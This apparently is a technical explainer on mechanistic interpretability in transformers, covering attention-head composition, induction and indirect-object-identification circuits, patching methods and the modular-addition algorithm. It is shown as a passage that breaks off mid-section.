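# Compositional and algorithmic circuits in transformers, and how direction-based methods might isolate them

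## Background: heads, the residual stream, circuits and directions

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Training sets a transformer's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Because engineers don't choose these numbers one by one, even a model's builders cannot say in advance how it arrives at a given answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse engineering a trained network into steps a person can follow. They mainly study circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out one behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text.

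Some circuits consist of a single component that performs one function. Others pass intermediate results along a chain of components, or carry out a recognisable procedure such as modular addition. Researchers have mostly described circuits by listing their components. Because one component may perform several functions at once, a finer description uses directions, which are vectors in the spaces through which components exchange information. It is still unclear how well directions can isolate a circuit with several steps.

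### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the model then carries one running vector per token position through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. After the last layer the vector at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum:

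$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})_i$$

Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. The small four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, six heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

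To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the final vector is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure how much each head or MLP adds directly to the logit of a given answer. But a head that adds nothing directly to the correct logit can still matter a great deal if a later head depends on its output.

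The residual stream also has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself, and it makes more sense to look at directions. MLP neurons differ because the non-linear function acts on each one individually, which ties the computation to those axes. Elhage and colleagues leave biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, out of their formulas. One can fold both into the weights, except for a normalisation scale factor that changes from input to input.

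### What one attention head computes

A head has four matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map the residual stream down to a smaller space, of 128 dimensions in the four-layer model above, and yield vectors known as the query, the key and the value. $W_O$ maps the result back up. Elhage and colleagues observed that these matrices only ever act in pairs, which leaves two matrices to understand:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

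Take a head working at position $i$. It first computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

In practice the model also divides the score by the square root of the key's dimension, a constant that one can absorb into $W_{QK}$. The head then turns its scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

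With three positions scoring 2, 0 and 0, for instance, the first receives a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. Finally the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy. If we record the attention weights and hold them fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

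Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but their rank cannot exceed the head's dimension. In a 768-dimensional stream, a head with 128 dimensions can read from and write to subspaces of at most 128 dimensions each. Two heads can therefore use separate subspaces and never interact. Their subspaces can also overlap, so that a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. This happens in the pairs that end in an induction head (a head that continues repeated sequences).

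### Circuits and how to test them

A model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Because every component writes to the shared residual stream, almost every earlier component connects to almost every later one. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model by current standards.

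The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier definition of a circuit used meaningful directions as nodes, so whole heads are a coarser unit.

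The crudest way to test whether a head belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means removing the head's output and seeing whether the behaviour suffers. The output can be set to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced the head's output with its mean over a set of reference sentences. They used reference sentences with three unrelated names because every sentence in their task repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit uses.

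Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value from the clean run.

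If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information relevant to the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It is rescaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean run's value. If the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, then patching recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, for a score of 0.75.

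Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. One can also patch corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that needs inputs from both A and B. Restoring only A or only B does nothing, because the other input is still wrong. Patching clean into corrupted therefore finds C but misses A and B, whereas corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either is enough, but corrupting either does nothing because the other still provides the input C needs. Chains of dependent heads behave like the first case, and heads that back each other up behave like the second.

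Patching also detects only components that are sensitive to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, for example, will not reveal the components that make the model answer with a city, since the answer to both prompts is a city. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the token embeddings, and in a test of factual recall the noise produced peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping words instead. A refinement called path patching changes only what one component passes to one chosen later component, which can separate a direct effect from an effect through an intermediary.

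These tests work on individual parts. Faithfulness is a score for the whole circuit, and it measures how closely the model behaves like its full self when only the circuit is left intact. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads (MLPs excepted, which they left running) and compared average logit differences. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. Many later papers measure against the corrupted prompt as well:

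$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(\text{circuit}) - L(\text{model on corrupted prompts})}{L(\text{model}) - L(\text{model on corrupted prompts})}$$

Here $L$ is the performance measure. The score looks like a percentage but has no bounds. Wu and Barez report a score of 2.15 on one exam question, because the full model did barely better on the original question than on the corrupted one, so the denominator was tiny. Their alternative score, which stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, is 0 for the same circuit.

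A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one suffices, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same parts. A smaller version of their circuit was about as faithful as the full circuit but did clearly worse on completeness when they knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads. The full circuit also failed when they searched for the most damaging sets to knock out.

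### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a vector, usually scaled to length 1, along which we measure other vectors. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, its value at some position is $h = (1, 7)$, and the direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$.

Projecting $h$ onto $v$ takes their dot product, $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 7 = 5$, which is the amount of $v$ in $h$. Subtracting $5v$ from $h$ removes the direction, giving $(-3, 4)$, whose projection onto $v$ is 0. Adding $5v$ to $h$ instead strengthens the direction, giving $(5, 10)$, whose projection is 10. Patching along the direction replaces the projection with its value from a different prompt. If that value is −5, $h$ becomes $(-7, 1)$, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. Inspecting the coordinates of $h$ one at a time would miss the projection of 5, because it depends on both.

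Several directions span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span this subspace, then $h - QQ^\top h$ is $h$ with its component in the subspace removed. Researchers can therefore ablate or patch small parts of what a head reads or writes, as well as whole heads.

Most work of this sort rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept as a direction and that its hidden state is roughly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. The hypothesis is best treated as an assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists dozens of papers that use it to justify their methods and far fewer that test it. Plenty of evidence supports the claim that some concepts are directions, but there are known counterexamples to the claim that all of them are. Language models arrange the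 days of the week in a circle, and numbers in some addition tasks along a spiral. A flat circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, so a method that allows only one direction per concept can't capture it, but one that allows subspaces might.

Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that papers often conflate: that a concept can be read off the activations, and that the model uses it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found much weaker evidence for the second than for the first. In two small Qwen models, a classifier given only the projections onto eight emotion directions distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Yet removing the space spanned by those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random subspaces that disturbed the activations by the same amount.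 On film-review sentences the difference was even smaller, and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the random controls, one could easily have attributed to the emotion directions damage that any removal of that size would cause.

### Where directions come from

One place to look for directions is the weight matrices themselves. The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

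$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece has rank one. It projects an input $x$ onto $v_k$, multiplies by the strength $\sigma_k$, and outputs the result along $u_k$. So $v_k$ is a read direction and $u_k$ is a write direction. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions.

For example, a matrix could have $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, $u_1 = (0, 1)$ and $\sigma_1 = 2$ for its first piece, and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, $u_2 = (1, 0)$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$ for its second. The vector $(1, 7)$ has a projection of 5 onto each read direction, so the first piece outputs $(0, 10)$, the second outputs $(2.5, 0)$, and the matrix outputs their sum, $(2.5, 10)$. Deleting the second piece would leave $(0, 10)$, which is most of the output.

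Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply this to the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. The labels "read" and "write" fit an OV matrix exactly, but a QK matrix only reads. Its score is a sum of terms $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$, where $u_k$ reads from the query position $i$ and $v_k$ reads from the key position $j$.

Directions can also come from activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) took the difference between a model's average activations on positive and negative adjectives as a candidate direction for sentiment. A direction found this way depends on the chosen examples. The SVD of a weight matrix uses no examples, so it doesn't show which of its pieces matter on a given prompt. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead uses training to split each weight matrix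 into rank-one subcomponents, which, like the pieces of an SVD, each have one read and one write direction.

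## Simple and compositional circuits

A single head or MLP explains the behaviour of a simple circuit, and it needs no intermediate result from another head. In a compositional circuit, a later component needs a result that an earlier component computed and wrote to the residual stream. Path patching between the two components can test for this need. If the patch breaks the behaviour, the circuit is compositional. If the behaviour survives, the later component either doesn't need the earlier one or can get the same result elsewhere.

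### Single heads

The clearest examples of simple circuits are in one-layer models, where no head can read another head's output. Elhage and colleagues studied such models without MLPs and found that most heads mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. By their measure, which they consider imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did significant copying. Each head implements what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which the head attends from B back to A and raises the logit of C. The QK matrix determines how much B attends to A, and the OV matrix determines how attending to A changes the logit of C, so the head can't treat all three tokens jointly. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

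Larger models contain single heads with more specialised functions. A successor head attends to an item in an ordered series and uses its OV matrix to raise the logit of the next item, so "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "third" to "fourth". Whether this circuit is simple depends on the head's input. Unless the head is in the first layer, it reads a residual stream that contains the outputs of earlier layers as well as the embedding of "Monday". Those layers may only change how the token is represented. If a fixed table from tokens to vectors could replace everything they added, their outputs contain no information beyond the token itself, and one can treat the table as the head's input and still call the circuit simple.

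A copy-suppression head is harder to classify as simple or compositional, because the answer depends on how one states the behaviour. The head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict as the next word and that also appears earlier in the text. To find that token, the head's query must contain the model's current guess. Earlier layers compute this guess from the context, so no table of tokens could replace the query. If the behaviour is "given a guess, lower it if the text already contains it", one head is enough and the circuit is simple. The circuit is compositional if the behaviour is "avoid wrongly repeating a word from the prompt", because it then includes whatever produced the guess. The distinction therefore only makes sense once one has specified the behaviour and what counts as input.

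### Query, key and value composition

A head reads the residual stream in three places, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$ and $r_i$ what an earlier head wrote there, and ignore all other components. The later head reads $e_i + r_i$, and its score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ expands into four terms:

$$(e_i + r_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + r_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$$

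In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the query, which gives the term $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$. In K-composition, it enters the key, which gives $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$. The last term, $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$, combines both. In V-composition, the earlier head's output enters the value, so the later head moves $W_{OV}\, r_j$ along with $W_{OV}\, e_j$.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. A pair of heads linked by V-composition behaves like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If the two heads have attention patterns $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$, the virtual head has the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The number of possible pairs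 grows with the square of the number of layers. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

These terms formally exist for every pair of heads in different layers, but many are close to zero because the later head reads little from the subspace the earlier head writes to. Composition scores, covered in a later section, are meant to measure this overlap from the weights.

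### How two heads make an induction circuit

The smallest well-understood compositional circuit continues a repeated sequence. Given A B … A, it predicts B. It needs an early-layer previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it, and an induction head in a later layer.

Write $e(T)$ for the embedding of token $T$, and let $Z$ be the token just before the second A. If the previous-token head's attention is perfect, then after it has run, B's position and the second A's position hold

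$$x_B = e(B) + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A), \qquad x_A = e(A) + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(Z)$$

The vector at B's position now includes a record that A came before it. The induction head, working at the second A, gives B's position the score

$$\begin{aligned} x_A^\top W_{QK}\, x_B ={}& e(A)^\top W_{QK}\, e(B) + e(A)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A) \\ &+ \big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e(Z)\big)^\top W_{QK}\, e(B) + \big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e(Z)\big)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A) \end{aligned}$$

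The head's attention to B comes from the K-composition term $e(A)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A)$, which contains A twice, once from the current position and once from the record at B's position. For any other position $j$, the corresponding term is $e(A)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$, where $t_{j-1}$ is the token before $j$. If the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ acts as a matching matrix, which gives a large score when the two tokens are the same and a small one when they differ, the head attends to whichever position follows an earlier A. Its OV matrix then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

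For example, suppose there are ten positions, the matching term is 6 at B's position, and all other terms are 0. The induction head then puts a weight of about 0.98 on B. Removing the previous-token head deletes every term that contains $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ and leaves only $e(A)^\top W_{QK}\, e(B)$, which is the same whether or not B ever followed A. In the example, all ten positions then score 0, and B's weight drops to 0.1. If we remove the induction head instead, the record $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A)$ remains at B's position, but the whole score and the copied output disappear, so nothing copies B to the end of the sequence.

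The induction head's value also includes $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(A)$, so its OV matrix could copy A as well as B. To avoid this, the head's QK matrix should read the previous-token head's subspace, and its OV matrix should mostly filter it out. A description in terms of subspaces can record this difference, which a list of the two heads leaves out.

Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. In their two-layer model, nearly all the composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. They later corrected a diagram of these measurements because of a software bug, but a separate ablation also showed that V-composition contributed little.

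The previous-token head's contribution can be almost entirely indirect. In a small model with two attention layers, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from a normal run and deleted the outputs of the first-layer heads. This removed those heads' direct effect on the logits but preserved their effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. A method that scored heads by their direct effect on the logits would have missed the first-layer half of the circuit. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads also contributed directly, possibly through skip-trigrams.

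Evidence from larger models shows less about whether heads compose. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a group of three to six heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, whose removal harmed induction much more than removing random heads from the same layers. The three largest models scored only 1% to 5% before any ablation, so their scores could not fall much. The harm from removing a group also doesn't show that its heads depend on each other. In one training run of the smallest model, where the task was to retrieve a codeword, all four heads in the group were in the first layer, so they ran in parallel and couldn't use each other's outputs.

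### Why composition needs depth

Since the induction circuit uses two layers, one might ask whether a single layer could do the same job differently. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that it can't unless it is very large. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, and solves the task on inputs of length $n$. Then for some constant $C$,

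$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

So a single layer has to grow in proportion to the input length $n$. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows with $\log n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds $k$ secret bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob holds an index $i^*$ and wants to learn the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice can send Bob one message but doesn't know his index, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now they jointly write the sequence

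$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The only earlier "?" comes directly before $f_{i^*}$, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs exactly the bit Bob wants. A head's output at the last position is one sum over positions divided by another, and Alice can compute her share of both sums without knowing the index. She sends Bob $m$ numbers and a normalising term for each head, or roughly $hmp$ bits in total. If that were much less than $k$, Bob would learn his bit from too short a message, which is impossible.

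The argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head can copy each $e_i$ into the position of $f_i$, after which Alice's share depends on Bob's index. The induction circuit relies on the same step. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) gives a construction with one head per layer and no MLPs that divides the work in the same way, with the first layer needing only relative positions and the second only similarity between tokens.

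The theorem holds whatever functions the one-layer model uses to compute queries, keys and values and to read out the answer, so adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help. But it concerns how the layer's required size grows with input length, and a wide enough layer could still handle short inputs. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments consistent with the theorem, in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models learned it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar one-layer limit for recognising correctly nested brackets.

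A related result concerns looking up one fact in order to look up another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider prompts that list facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor" and then ask for the profession of John's mother. The answer is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ gives the mother and $f$ the profession. If each function covers $n$ items, a single layer with $H$ heads of output dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision can't always answer correctly when

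$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

Describing an arbitrary $f$ takes $n \log_2 n$ bits, but the layer can bring only $H$ summed vectors and their normalisers to the query position. Even if the layer were given $g(x)$, it would still have to send a description of $f$ through them.

Most practical prompts are also far from this limit. A layer the size of those in GPT-2 small, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions at 16-bit precision, gives $12 \times 65 \times 16 = 12{,}480$, so the theorem applies only when $n$ exceeds about 1,200. Two lists of 1,200 facts wouldn't fit into that model's window of 1,024 tokens. The theorem also never guarantees an error rate above one in three, averaged over random functions and queries. It applies to a layer that reads separate facts, whereas a late layer in a deep model reads vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models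 share the weakness, but they offer only anecdotal evidence for two-function composition. Their theorem for any number of layers concerns other tasks and assumes an unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that transformers don't need an extra layer for every extra step in a task called $k$-hop induction. For example, the sequence "baebcabebdea" ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The second hop starts from that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

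A transformer can solve the $k$-hop task with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers and one head per layer. The first two layers carry out ordinary induction at every position at once, so each position holds a pointer to the place one hop away. In the next layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the place it points to, which gives it a pointer to the place two hops away. Each further layer doubles the number of hops. Among models of two to six layers trained on sequences of 100 tokens, the six-layer model did well up to 16 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the four-layer model up to 4. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate pointers.

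The claim that depth must grow with $\log k$ depends on more assumptions. It assumes a conjecture about parallel computing that distinguishing one large cycle from two cycles half its size takes a number of communication rounds proportional to the logarithm of the large cycle's size. It also requires $k$ to grow as a power of the input length, at most its square root, and the number of heads times the dimension to stay below roughly $k$.

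The doubling construction shows that a search for intermediate variables can miss a compositional circuit. A person following 16 hops would pass through the third hop, but the final position in this construction holds pointers only for hops 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A search for the third hop at that position would fail even though the circuit gives the right answer.

Some harder versions of a task need no extra depth. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can represent induction heads that match the last $k$ tokens rather than one, for any $k$. A transformer can match those tokens in parallel, whereas each hop depends on where the last one ended. The doubling shortcut isn't always available. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as a round of messages of limited size and proves that composing $L$ functions in sequence is hard for an $L$-layer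 transformer with causal attention.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition. Its task, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", is known as indirect object identification (IOI). Roughly speaking, the circuit detects which name is repeated, steers attention away from it and copies the other one. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

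| Head class | Heads | Position where it acts | What it does | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Records that "John" came just before | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attends to "went" and also signals a repeat | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
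| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and brings the signal to the end | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to | Logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Copies the answer when the name movers are missing | Logits |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John". The longest chain runs from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head, then to the values of an S-inhibition head, and finally to the queries of a name mover. Only the name mover writes the answer directly. Name movers are copying heads, and without the S-inhibition signal they would show little preference for "Mary" over "John". According to Wang and colleagues, this signal contains the identity of the repeated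 name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

The circuit is also more complicated than a single chain of steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads provide two routes to the same signal, so removing one doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. The negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, much as a copy-suppression head would. Other models can use different heads and attention patterns for the same task, which is one reason multi-step circuits are hard to find.

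### Compositional tasks and compositional circuits

A compositional task is one whose answer we naturally define through an intermediate result. In the IOI task, we first find the repeated name and then choose the other. A model can solve such a task without containing a compositional circuit, as Adhikari (2025) found in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*.

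Adhikari trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, after which the model must give the name that appeared only once. The names come from a set of six, and the residual stream has eight dimensions. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. Adding a second head to the layer brought accuracy to 100%, although neither head received the other's output.

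A little arithmetic shows why one layer can be enough. Let one head copy the average of the first two names, and let the other subtract whichever name is in third place. For the names Mary, John, John this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Mary} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{John} - \text{John} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Mary} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{John}$$

and Mary wins. For Mary, John, Mary the same rule favours John. No head has to work out which name is the duplicate. The trained heads divided the work in a similar way, though less cleanly. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two name vectors, and the second's was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. By the definitions above, these are two simple circuits whose outputs add up.

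Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which did use composition, so the same task can produce either kind of circuit depending on the architecture. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the value and 27% for the key. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but by these figures the query and the value mattered most.

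Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models have to do many things at once. That may be true, but the symbolic task is also easier than the original. The repeated name is always in third place, so a head can find it by position, which it couldn't do in ordinary sentences. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't measure performance on new inputs. The experiment shows that a compositional description of a task doesn't guarantee a compositional circuit, but not that GPT-2 small could have solved the original task without one.

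*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) studied whether a model reuses the same components for different parts of a task, using ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of them take a single string and, for example, copy it, reverse it or repeat it twice. The other four take two strings and join them or delete one. The researchers trained one model on all ten operations. It has about 58 million parameters, with six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output.

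To find a circuit, they gave every output activation of the attention and MLP layers a switch with a value between 0 and 1. They trained the switches to keep the model's output the same while leaving as few as possible on, and gradually forced each one to 0 or 1. They replaced activations that were switched off with their mean values. As a check, they wrote four of the operations as short programs and compiled these into transformer weights, so that the correct circuits were known. The method recovered every neuron in those circuits.

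The faithfulness score compares the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model, with 1 for a perfect match. All six single-string circuits scored at least 0.94 on their own operation. Some also worked on related operations, but this often held in only one direction. The circuit for repeating a string got 90% of copying problems exactly right, whereas the copying circuit got none of the repeating problems right, even though repeating a string amounts to copying it twice. The circuit for swapping two strings solved 88% of the problems that required deleting the second string, but the deletion circuit solved no swapping problems.

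The faithfulness scores can make circuits look more interchangeable than they are. On "echo", an operation that copies a string and then repeats its last symbol, the copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.74 but an accuracy of 0%. The correct outputs for copying and echo differ only at the end, so averaging over the whole output hides this difference. At the positions where the correct outputs differ, the copying circuit's faithfulness was only 0.47.

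Mondorf and colleagues also report notable overlap between the components of circuits for similar operations, and that combining circuits through set operations could account for the model's behaviour on further tasks. This is good evidence that related behaviours share components. But taking the union of two circuits only keeps the components of both, so it doesn't show that one circuit's result feeds into the other, as the previous-token head's result feeds into the induction head. Showing that would require an intervention on the connection between them.

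## Algorithmic circuits

Tracing which components depend on which shows how information moves through a circuit, but not what procedure the circuit follows, if any. An algorithmic circuit is one whose intermediate values follow the steps of a stated procedure across the whole range of inputs. A claim that a circuit is algorithmic has to pass three tests:

1. Someone can state the procedure fully enough to work out the output for every input in the range.
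2. The values that the procedure computes along the way, its intermediate variables, have identifiable places in the network.
3. Setting one of these variables to a new value changes the model's output to what the procedure gives for that value.

Correct answers alone don't show that a model has learned an algorithm, because a memorised table would also produce them. Even a circuit that passes all three tests could be wired in several ways, since, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out, many different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

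### Algorithmic versus compositional

A circuit can be algorithmic without any attention head depending on another. The standard example is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, as a clock does with hours. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on this task with every attention weight held constant. This makes the network equivalent to an MLP, but it still learned a recognisable procedure.

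In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. When the set was small, the model learned to identify which chain had produced a sequence and to retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. This circuit needs the attention and the MLP of both layers. Roughly, the first layer records pairs of neighbouring states, and the second pools them into a summary of the chain, which it uses to predict the next state.

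That circuit is clearly compositional but only weakly algorithmic. It identifies the chain and then looks it up, but most of the answer comes from the memorised table, and the model fails on any chain outside the training set. When trained on a large enough set of chains, the same architecture instead learned an induction circuit, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself and so also works on new chains.

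### Modular addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of an algorithmic circuit. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Because the heads are in the same layer, none can use another's output, but the MLP depends on them to move information about the two numbers to the position where the model outputs the sum.

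The procedure treats each number as an angle. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The model then takes three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into two values, $C_a = \cos(w_k a)$ and $S_a = \sin(w_k a)$, and turns $b$ into $C_b$ and $S_b$ in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = C_a C_b - S_a S_b$$

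$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = S_a C_b + C_a S_b$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

and add up the results for several values of $k$ to give the logit of $c$.

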